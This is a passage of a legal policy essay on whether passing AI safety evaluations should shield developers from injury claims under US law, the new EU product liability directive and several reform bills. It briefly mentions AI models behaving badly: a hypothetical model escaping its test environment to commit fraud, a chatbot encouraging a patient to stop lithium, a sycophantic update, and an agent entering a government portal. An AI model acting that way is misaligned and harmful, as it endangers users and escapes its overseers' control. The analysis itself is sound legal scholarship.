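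If Congress did make safety evaluations mandatory, their effect on a claim would depend largely on which risks they governed. The Texas court refused to apply the presumption in an earlier case, *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), where an airbag failed to open. The federal crash test measured how well airbags protected people when they opened, not how often they failed to open. If a mandatory test checked a model's answers to single questions about suicide, and a user came to harm after months of conversation, the claimant would compare the case to *Kia*. The developer would have a good reply only if the regulator had considered long conversations and decided not to require tests of them, as the car regulator had considered the misuse of detachable belts.

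### When federal law displaces the claim

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it can end an injury claim however dangerous the product was.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The FDA had examined the catheter in detail and approved it, and the federal medical device statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements. The US Supreme Court rejected the patient's claims because they would amount to an extra requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had merely cleared as equivalent to an older device.

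Preemption can apply even when a statute preserves ordinary injury claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Regulators had deliberately allowed carmakers to choose among several safety systems, and the court held that liability for not choosing airbags would undermine that policy.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug whose label the FDA had approved. The Court reasoned that the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and that Congress had not barred such claims over prescription drugs.

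The court's newest ruling, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, favours manufacturers. The justices decided it by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law bars a claim that a weedkiller needed a cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved its label without one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products covered by similar statutes, including non-prescription drugs and cosmetics. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reports the dissent's warning that manufacturers may now have less reason to seek new warnings when evidence of a risk emerges.

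None of these rulings currently protects AI developers, because models don't need federal approval before release. If Congress created an approval system, the wording of the statute would matter most. With a clause like the one for medical devices, a developer whose model had passed a full federal safety review might be as well protected as the catheter's manufacturer in *Riegel*. A test that only measured the model's capabilities would be closer to the limited review in *Lohr*. Without such a clause, claimants could rely on *Wyeth*, since a developer can usually improve a model or its warnings without asking permission. Following even a demanding private standard or internal framework cannot by itself preempt a claim.

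### Punitive damages

Compliance often helps a defendant more with punitive damages than with liability. Punitive damages generally require conduct such as conscious disregard for people's safety, and a company that followed the recognised rules can argue that it was trying to be safe. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied with the relevant standards. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment*, for example, a forklift had met both federal and industry standards, and the judge dismissed the claim for punitive damages before trial.

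The Pinto case shows why this protection is incomplete. Ford met the federal standard, but its own tests had revealed a danger that the standard did not cover. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its model passed every required evaluation but an internal test or staff complaint had revealed the problem that later hurt someone.

A good result from a government-run test for the relevant danger would be strong evidence that the developer believed its model was safe. Following a consensus standard would also help the developer if the standard addressed that danger. A developer that met only its own framework would have to show that it set the thresholds in good faith. If it had loosened a threshold shortly before release so that the model could pass, the framework could become evidence for the claimant.

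## How the European Union's new liability rules treat a compliant model

Developers that sell AI models in Europe face a new product liability law from 9 December 2026, and passing every required evaluation will rarely defeat a claim under it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules dating from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. No court has yet applied it to an AI model.

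### Where and when the directive applies

A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve, and each state must then pass its own legislation, a step called transposition. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

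If a member state is late in putting the directive into national law, courts there cannot enforce it directly against a private company. An injured person will have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

The new rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

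A model already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, under which it was disputed whether software counted as a product. A chatbot may soon come under the new rules, however, because a product that its maker substantially modifies counts as a new one. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and alters or increases the danger. Replacing the underlying model could well qualify, though a small adjustment to the chatbot's tone probably would not.

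### Software, its makers and the harm they pay for

American courts are still arguing over whether an AI model is a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here as it stood shortly before publication, lists software as a product in Article 4. Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges without binding them, confirm that this includes AI systems, whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore not help the company under the directive.

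The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer could plausibly argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the newspaper only printed what a columnist wrote, whereas a chatbot's software generates the reply itself. The recitals also state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. I think claimants have the stronger argument, though the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

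The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts its own name on something another company made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures someone, even if the business was not at fault. The company that supplied the model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The victim can recover the full amount from either company. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the app that uses the model or from the app maker's instructions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

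The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" covers the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market. This could fill part of the gap that Ramakrishnan found in American law, where a developer that never sells its model faces no product claim. The recitals' examples of products first put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices, so it is unclear how far the rule applies to an AI company's internal work.

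Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

Psychological harm counts only if it affects the victim's general health badly enough that it could require treatment. Psychosis caused by a chatbot would qualify, but merely being upset would not. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A European agency in the position of Services Australia, whose portal an OpenAI agent entered, would have no claim either, because it is not an individual.

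Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting users' personal data for most purposes other than security. The recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, study, change and share the software. Some developers publish their models' weights under stricter terms, so not every downloadable model would qualify. When a company builds an exempt model into a paid app, the company, rather than the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

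### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that European or national law requires. Failing either test is enough, so even if a model meets every legal requirement, the court must still consider whether it is as safe as a person is entitled to expect.

The first alternative resembles the American consumer expectations test. Judges consider how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more than users have come to accept. They weigh all the circumstances, including those listed in Article 7, such as the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, any ability to keep learning after release, and the relevant safety requirements. A developer can therefore cite its evaluations, but only as one circumstance among many. Article 7 also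 lists recalls, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

One of the recitals says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a chatbot developer's notice that its model makes mistakes would not be enough. Under the same recital, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would therefore probably carry less weight in a European court, although Article 13 allows judges to reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was also at fault.

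Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one, including an updated version of the same product, exists or comes out later. This helps developers, but a claimant could still use the newer version as evidence of what people were entitled to expect, provided that other evidence supported the same conclusion.

The claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design. European judges have sometimes weighed costs and benefits when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, so a developer could still argue that a safer model would have been much less useful. How strict the test is will depend on the judges. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies damages.

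### Obtaining evidence and shifting the burden of proof

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. Since the developer holds most of the records, Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. They can also require the developer to present complicated material in an understandable form.

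According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order a developer to produce a table of every safety test run on a model version, with the failures marked. The same power probably would not let a court make the developer replay the claimant's conversations on the old model, because that would produce evidence that did not exist before.

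Article 10 then lightens the claimant's burden. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that injured the claimant.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes.

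The directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, but it does not presume that a compliant product is safe. If a developer skipped a required test for hacking ability, for example, the presumption would not help a user whom the model had talked into self-harm.

For AI, the broadest presumption may be the one for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving their case, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. These claimants only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and under them a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this threshold, and Reed Smith thinks the courts may have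 to decide whether the directive allows it.

Developers can rebut all these presumptions. A good evaluation of the danger at issue would help them do so, and this is probably where a test record is most useful under the directive.

### Why compliance is rarely a defence

Article 11 lists the defences, which the company has to prove. One applies where the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". According to the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect, so having run every evaluation required by the AI Act is not enough on its own.

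Suppose a law required every chatbot to show a particular crisis number whenever a user mentioned suicide, and the number was wrong. A chatbot that showed the number would be unsafe because its developer had obeyed the law, so the defence would apply. If the same chatbot encouraged the user to die, the defence would fail, because no law required that reply. A duty to test a model also does not require the developer to leave any flaw in it, so the developer could have met the duty and sold a safer model.

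The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the AI Act does not prevent a model from being found defective. It concerns whether a developer has met its duties under that Act, and a developer can meet them all with a model that is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a developer that followed one would find it hard to argue that the law caused the defect.

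### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a company also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A developer that found no problem in 3,000 test conversations would still have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

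A German ruling from 1995 suggests that the development-risk defence would not cover a failure so rare that only tens of millions of trials would reveal it. A reusable mineral-water bottle had exploded because of a fine crack, and the Federal Court of Justice refused the defence because the trade knew that bottles could crack, even if nobody could have detected the flaw in that one. Developers similarly know that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm, although they may be unable to predict which conversation will go wrong. The comparison is imperfect, since the bottle had a manufacturing defect, while a model's flaw is in every copy. The defence seems to fit best where a model develops a tendency that no researcher had described.

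Member states may depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Updates under the manufacturer's control

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to argue that a defect arose only after the product left their hands. Article 11 keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, as a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers plainly can.

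If OpenAI had released its sycophantic GPT-4o update under these rules, it could not have defended itself by showing that the original version was sound. It also could not have used that defense if it had learned of a dangerous tendency and done nothing. The directive does not require companies to issue updates, but a company that could have made its product safe and did not cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release.

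Control also affects the development risk defence. The relevant knowledge includes what became available while the manufacturer still controlled the product, so a developer that keeps a model running for two years probably has to keep up with research into its dangers throughout that time. A developer that publishes weights for download has less control. Anyone else who then substantially retrains the model and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer.

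### A compliant model that injures a user

Suppose a man in Hamburg takes lithium for bipolar disorder. In March 2027 he begins talking every night to a chatbot running on a model that an American developer released that January. Over two months, its replies begin to support his belief that lithium is dulling his mind, and they help him plan how to stop taking it. He becomes manic and spends five weeks in hospital. The developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice and met all its duties under the AI Act.

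The directive applies because the model is a product released after 8 December. Mania is a recognised illness, so the man has suffered damage that the directive covers. His lost wages count as well, because they result from the injury. If the chatbot had only given him bad investment advice, he would have no claim under the directive.

He cannot use the presumption of defectiveness for broken safety rules, because the developer broke none. But his chat log makes the claim plausible, so he can ask for the developer's medical tests, complaints from other users and any automatic warnings about his account. If these records show that the model often supported patients' views over their doctors' advice, he can prove the defect directly. If they are inconclusive, he can argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is at least likely.

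The developer would cite its evaluations in response. Those required by the AI Act mainly concern large-scale dangers, so they show little about how the model responds to someone who wants to stop taking his medicine. The compliance defence fails because no law required the chatbot to reply as it did. The development risk defence also looks weak, since the TAF-MED study had reported in 2026 that models often give unsafe answers to people treating their own conditions.

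The developer's best defense would be to dispute causation, because people with bipolar disorder sometimes stop taking lithium without any encouragement. The court might also reduce the damages if the claimant had carelessly ignored his doctor. Still, he would probably win if his psychiatrist could persuade the judge that the conversations changed what he did.

### Where American law differs

The same man might also win in the United States. He would face obstacles there that the directive removes, but some US rules would be more favorable to him.

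| Question | EU directive | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Yes | Unsettled |
| Must the claimant propose a safer design? | No | In practice, in most states |
| What does compliance with safety rules do? | It is one circumstance among many | It is evidence in most states, but some presume a compliant product safe, and federal law can displace the claim |
| What does breaking a safety rule do? | It creates a presumption of defect, which the developer can rebut | Under the Restatement (Third), it makes the product defective for that risk |
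| Who bears the risk of an undiscoverable design defect? | Usually the claimant, if the developer proves that nobody could have found it | Usually the claimant, except under some consumer expectations tests |

The difference is greatest where an American legislature has protected compliant companies. Only the EU, not a member state, could introduce a presumption like the Texas one that helped Honda. Article 3 forbids national rules that are more or less strict than the directive, unless the directive provides otherwise, and Article 15 forbids national laws that limit or exclude a company's liability to the victim.

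American claimants can generally demand more documents before trial than European claimants can, and a jury may award them punitive damages, whereas the directive provides only for compensation.

### The withdrawn AI directive and the UK

Under the directive, people can still sue for carelessness under national law, which may be their only option for financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026. One Green member wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI, not just finished products. The centre-right replied that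 the AI Act was enough, but that Act sets duties and penalties for developers and does not compensate the people their models injure.

Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive and does not mention software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025, partly because of AI and other digital products. But CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) lists Northern Ireland alongside the member states that have to implement the new directive, so an injured user in Belfast may eventually have a clearer claim than one in London.

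## Whether passing the evaluations should protect a developer from liability

American and European law mostly treat a passed evaluation as evidence in the developer's favour, not as a defence. Reformers disagree about whether to keep that rule, and their ideas are still only proposals. Some would protect developers from certain claims if they meet an outside standard. Others would write the present rule into statute. A third group would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophes their models cause, no matter how careful the developers were.

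### Ball's certificate

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most developed case for protecting developers. Under this proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that were certified would be immune from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

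Under Ball's proposal, if a customer used a certified developer's model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. If the model escaped from the developer's own test environment and committed the same fraud, the victims could sue the developer, because the proposal keeps liability for a company's own use of its models. It therefore would not have protected OpenAI from liability for its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The proposal would also preserve claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

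The shield would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from one that stopped meeting the standards. The commission could revoke the licence of a private body that had been negligent, for example by ignoring breaches, and every developer that body had certified would immediately lose protection. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient certifier. It might, but the commission would probably hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry.

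Ball argues mainly by analogy with telephones and electricity. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because people use such technologies in so many ways that the provider could not sensibly be held liable for every use. Legislators regulate the provider instead. Ball doubts that negligence law's limit to foreseeable harm would help a company that sells intelligence, because intelligence is involved in almost everything people do. He imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone sells water from a spring that gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers then did, nobody would stay in the business for long.

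Ball also has practical objections to lawsuits. Claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects that anyone it injured would have pursued Anthropic, regardless of its share of the blame. He also doesn't want judges and jurors with no technical expertise to write the first rules for AI based on the facts of whichever cases happened to reach court. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

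The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model may compose them, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball's list of safeguards includes resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests, and he says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for them. That is a good reason to expect developers to prevent some misuse. Ball's certifiers would hold them to that expectation before any harm occurred, and courts would do so afterwards through negligence claims.

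The shield's effect on the chatbot suits is also unclear. It would probably stop the claim of the woman who blames ChatGPT for encouraging the Florida State University shooter. Adam Raine's parents could reply that their son was using the product in an ordinary way and that its design was dangerous. But OpenAI already calls what he did misuse, so if a statute protected developers from "misuse" claims without defining the word, the two sides would also dispute what it meant.

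California's legislature has considered a similar scheme. Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. An early version would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if their model was certified when the injury happened. This defence was broader than Ball's shield because it was not limited to misuse, so it could have covered a chatbot that harmed an ordinary user. The bill stalled in 2025.

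### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Two proposals in the US House of Representatives also use licensed private checkers, but they give the immunity to the checkers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Both would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks.

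Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Neither text protects a developer from liability when its model passes the evaluations. If a model an IVO had approved caused a disaster, victims could still sue the company that built it, and the IVO's report would be a piece of evidence.

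Protecting the auditor from liability makes some sense, since an auditor working for a fee could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to. But it also gives the auditor less reason to be careful. To keep auditors careful, the FRONTIER Act relies instead on the threat of losing their licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

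Under the bill, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. American courts refuse to make this aggregate comparison in design cases. A very useful model could pass the bill's test while lacking a cheap safeguard, so the IVO's approval would not settle whether a jury should find the model defective. This matters a great deal if anyone later proposes to make that approval a defence.

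Both texts would also displace some state law. The June draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but it expressly preserves remedies under state common law. The July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting obligations related to catastrophic risk on developers. It exempts generally applicable laws and state laws that protect minors, including from content promoting self-harm.

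The July bill has no separate sentence about common-law remedies. But negligence and product liability law apply to everyone, so ordinary injury claims would probably survive. A state statute that created liability only for AI developers would be easier to challenge, at least where it touched on audits or disclosure.

Neither text is close to becoming law. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers expected the June draft to fail. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

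### Keeping test results as evidence

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the opposite approach. Their AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would make AI systems products under federal law and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Much of it follows the Restatement (Third), including the requirement of a reasonable alternative design, the exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs and the inference of a defect from certain accidents. It also copies the rule on compliance, so breaking a safety regulation would make an AI system defective for the risks that regulation covers, while obeying one would only be evidence that the system was not defective.

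Bexis (2025), in a blog on drug and medical-device litigation, calls the rule on compliance "biased" and notes that it goes further than the EU directive, which only presumes a defect after a violation. The rule is imbalanced, but it matches existing American law, and it makes sense as long as safety regulations are only minimum standards.

The bill's strict liability provision could matter more to a developer with a good test record, because the developer would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if it had "exercised all possible care". The requirement to propose an alternative design refers to the bill's separate claim for careless design, so a court would have to decide whether claimants could avoid that requirement by suing under strict liability. If they could, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had tested diligently or that the claimant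 had not proposed a better design.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, presents liability as an alternative to detailed regulation. The bill prescribes no particular steps, so each company could decide how to make its products safe. The bill's supporters, who have interests of their own, include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which acts for many of the families suing OpenAI. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as still in committee.

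The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislators called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Under section 6(d), compliance with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". Section 7(a) adds that a developer cannot rely on the state of the art alone if its model fell short of the practices the bill describes. Judge Hand similarly held that industry custom did not excuse tug owners for failing to equip their tugs with radios.

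The bill is more specific than the Senate's about what good testing involves. Section 7(d) directs courts to consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence, including:

- evaluations of whether the model could contribute to death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or large-scale damage
- adversarial testing by people with enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures
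- separate tests for each high-risk field in which people will foreseeably use the model
- tests, under realistic conditions, of the controls that let a person direct or stop the model
- records of the methods, the results and any decision to release the model despite a known risk
- new tests after a significant change to the model or to how it is deployed.

Several of these items would have mattered for GPT-4o. The list includes psychological harm, and OpenAI released the sycophantic update without a test for sycophancy.

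Developers would also have to keep their test records for at least six years. If a developer could not produce records relevant to a claim, the court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing material would have hurt the developer. This could arguably also apply to a developer that has no records because it never ran the test, which would reduce the advantage of not looking for problems.

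The list does mix judging a product with judging its maker. Unlike California's current instruction, the Institute's bill would make the developer's diligence a factor in whether the design is defective. Careful developers might benefit, because jurors who are allowed to count poor testing against a model will probably also count good testing in its favor.

### Liability regardless of care

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced systems should carry strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. Under negligence law, jurors must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, although the developer knows much more than they do about which precautions are possible. A developer that must pay for the harm regardless has a reason to look for precautions that nobody outside the company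 has thought of, and to consider whether releasing the model is worth the risk. On this view, a court has no reason to study the test record, since the developer was in the best position to know whether the tests were any good.

Strict liability fails if the developer would go bankrupt before paying. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 20 chance of a modest accident with the same cause. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $200 million. If a court adds $4 billion in punitive damages whenever the modest accident happens, the developer's expected liability rises by the same $200 million (a twentieth of $4 billion). The developer then has a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could not pay for one.

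Courts could not do this under the usual rules, which reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would produce an award ten times too large.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a second model bill, which would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. It compares frontier AI development with blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. Victims would not have to prove a defect, because the companies hold the evidence about a model's design, training and safety.

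The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Liability would fall on the companies that train or control frontier models, not on the businesses that build products with them. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The bill may cover more than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because it counts harm that builds up over any 12-month period as well as harm from a single event. If lawyers could attribute 100 suicides in a year to one model, the bill might apply, whereas California's SB 53 would treat them as separate incidents. A family that had lost one child would have no claim under the bill unless 99 other deaths could be linked to the same model, but the family could still sue for negligence or a defective product.

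The comparison with explosives can be challenged because American courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are not in common use. Very few companies train frontier models, but many people use them, so the answer could depend on whether a court regarded training or use as the dangerous activity. A legislature could avoid the problem by creating the liability in a statute, as the Institute proposes.

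### Who knows enough to set the standard

Ball and Weil agree that developers know more about their models than courts do, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Ball wants specialists with inside access to check the developer's precautions before anyone is hurt. Weil would let the developer choose its own precautions and hold it liable for any resulting harm.

In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better where companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that regulation works better where a company could not pay for the harm or would probably never face a suit. By that test, regulation is better suited to the risk of an attack with an engineered virus, because the developer could not pay for the harm and government scientists may know things about biological weapons that neither the company nor a jury knows.

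Even someone who accepts a liability shield for weapons would find it hard to justify one for chatbot injuries. Families can identify the developer, the developer can afford to pay damages, and no regulator seems to have studied the danger in any depth. A jury that has read months of chat messages may know more about how the product failed than any official.

Ball does not think a government agency would be much better informed than a jury. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls with outdated computer systems and, in his view, too little money. He expects private certifiers to hire faster and make more use of AI. But many of the people they would need work in the AI industry or have a financial stake in it. He suggests making staff sell their investments in the industry and capping the share of staff who come from it. Those rules would help,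 but developers would still choose their own certifier, partly on price.

### Whether standards can keep up

Supporters say licensed verifiers solve the problem of outdated rules. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge each developer's safeguards instead of writing technical standards into law. A verifier would have to report within seven days of concluding that new information had invalidated an earlier finding, and would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

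Ball's annual audit is slower than that. Developers update their models often, so a certificate could easily predate the version that hurt someone. This is why Ball would certify the company instead of each model. That makes sense for judging a company's security or management, but it is less helpful to a court that has to decide whether a particular version was safe.

An outdated test also does more harm if passing it gives the developer immunity than if the result is only evidence. A jury can discount the evidence once the claimant's expert explains that the test is old, but immunity defeats the claim however old the test is, unless the certifier has already acted. This is a strong reason not to make any result conclusive while evaluation methods are changing as quickly as they are now.

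### Building to the test

Protecting a certified developer from liability can also weaken its reasons to fix dangers that the certifier has not thought of. Suppose a certifier tests for fraud but does not know about a second hazard, which the developer could fix for $5 million, preventing $40 million of injuries. A developer that expects to pay for those injuries has a reason to spend the $5 million. If its certificate protects it from claims over both hazards, its only remaining reason is the risk to its reputation. Limiting the protection to claims about fraud would restore the financial reason to fix the second hazard.

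It seems essential that passing an evaluation should protect a developer only from liability for the dangers the evaluation tests for. Ball would say that competing certifiers can improve their standards, and that a reckless developer loses its protection anyway. But a certifier can add a test only for a danger it knows about, and a developer that is careless but not reckless would keep its protection.

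### Effects on investigation and release

Liability can discourage developers from investigating their models, because bad results may become evidence against them. Protection from liability would remove that fear, but unconditional protection would also remove the financial reason to investigate. It would be better to protect developers in exchange for disclosure, so that a developer gains by reporting a problem and loses by hiding it. Ball's exception for deceit partly achieves this.

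Fear of liability can also keep useful products off the market. Ball says that by the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment had trouble finding affordable insurance, and sometimes couldn't get any, because nobody could predict what juries would award. AI developers could face a similar problem. The suits over ChatGPT have not stopped OpenAI from releasing new models so far, but this is weak evidence that liability won't deter developers, since no jury has yet ordered OpenAI to pay.

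The Institute's catastrophe bill would leave everyday uses under ordinary tort law, so a developer would have no new reason to make its chatbot refuse questions about drug doses. But the developer could have a strong reason to withhold a model that might help someone make a weapon, and the Institute would regard that as a success. Publishing weights would become much riskier for developers because they cannot monitor or update copies that other people have downloaded. Ball objects that almost any liability rule would burden open models more for the same reason.

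### Who pays for the remaining harm

Even a model that passes every reasonable test will sometimes injure people. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those injuries, up to the limit of its assets and insurance. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear the loss themselves if the developer was careful. Ball's shield would extend that result to the victims of some careless developers, because a developer would not lose the shield through ordinary negligence. Those victims could sue only the person who misused the model, and fraudsters and gunmen can rarely pay.

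Ball criticises the tort system because only about half of the money reaches victims and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He contrasts it with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an administrative scheme that delivers an estimated 85 per cent to victims. At those rates, getting $100 million to injured people costs about $200 million through the courts and about $118 million through a scheme like the vaccine program.

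That is a good argument for replacing some lawsuits with a fund. Ball's proposal does not include a fund, so the people whose claims it barred would get nothing from the developer. He also calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave taxpayers to deal with the consequences of AI misuse, and says developers must bear at least a meaningful part of the cost. Developers would spend something to comply with a certifier's standards, but none of that money would go to the injured.

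### When a compliance defence makes sense

These arguments do not rule out a compliance defence everywhere. One could be fair if all of the following were true:

- Someone independent of the developer chose the test and checked the result.
- The test covered the danger that injured the claimant, in conditions close to real use.
- Whoever set the required result had compared safer designs and their costs.
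- The developer had disclosed what it knew about the danger.
- The result applied to the version that caused the harm.
- The injured person could get compensation from another source.

The seat-belt rule in the Honda case met several of these conditions, since the regulator had considered how people might misuse a detachable belt. It did not meet the last one, and Sarah Milburn lost the damages the trial court had awarded her.

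California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both let developers write their own evaluation criteria. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be separate from the developer, but it would not have to compare a model's design with alternatives. None of these regimes requires a test of how a model responds to one suicidal user over several months, so passing their evaluations could not justify a defence against the families now suing OpenAI.

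### Middle options

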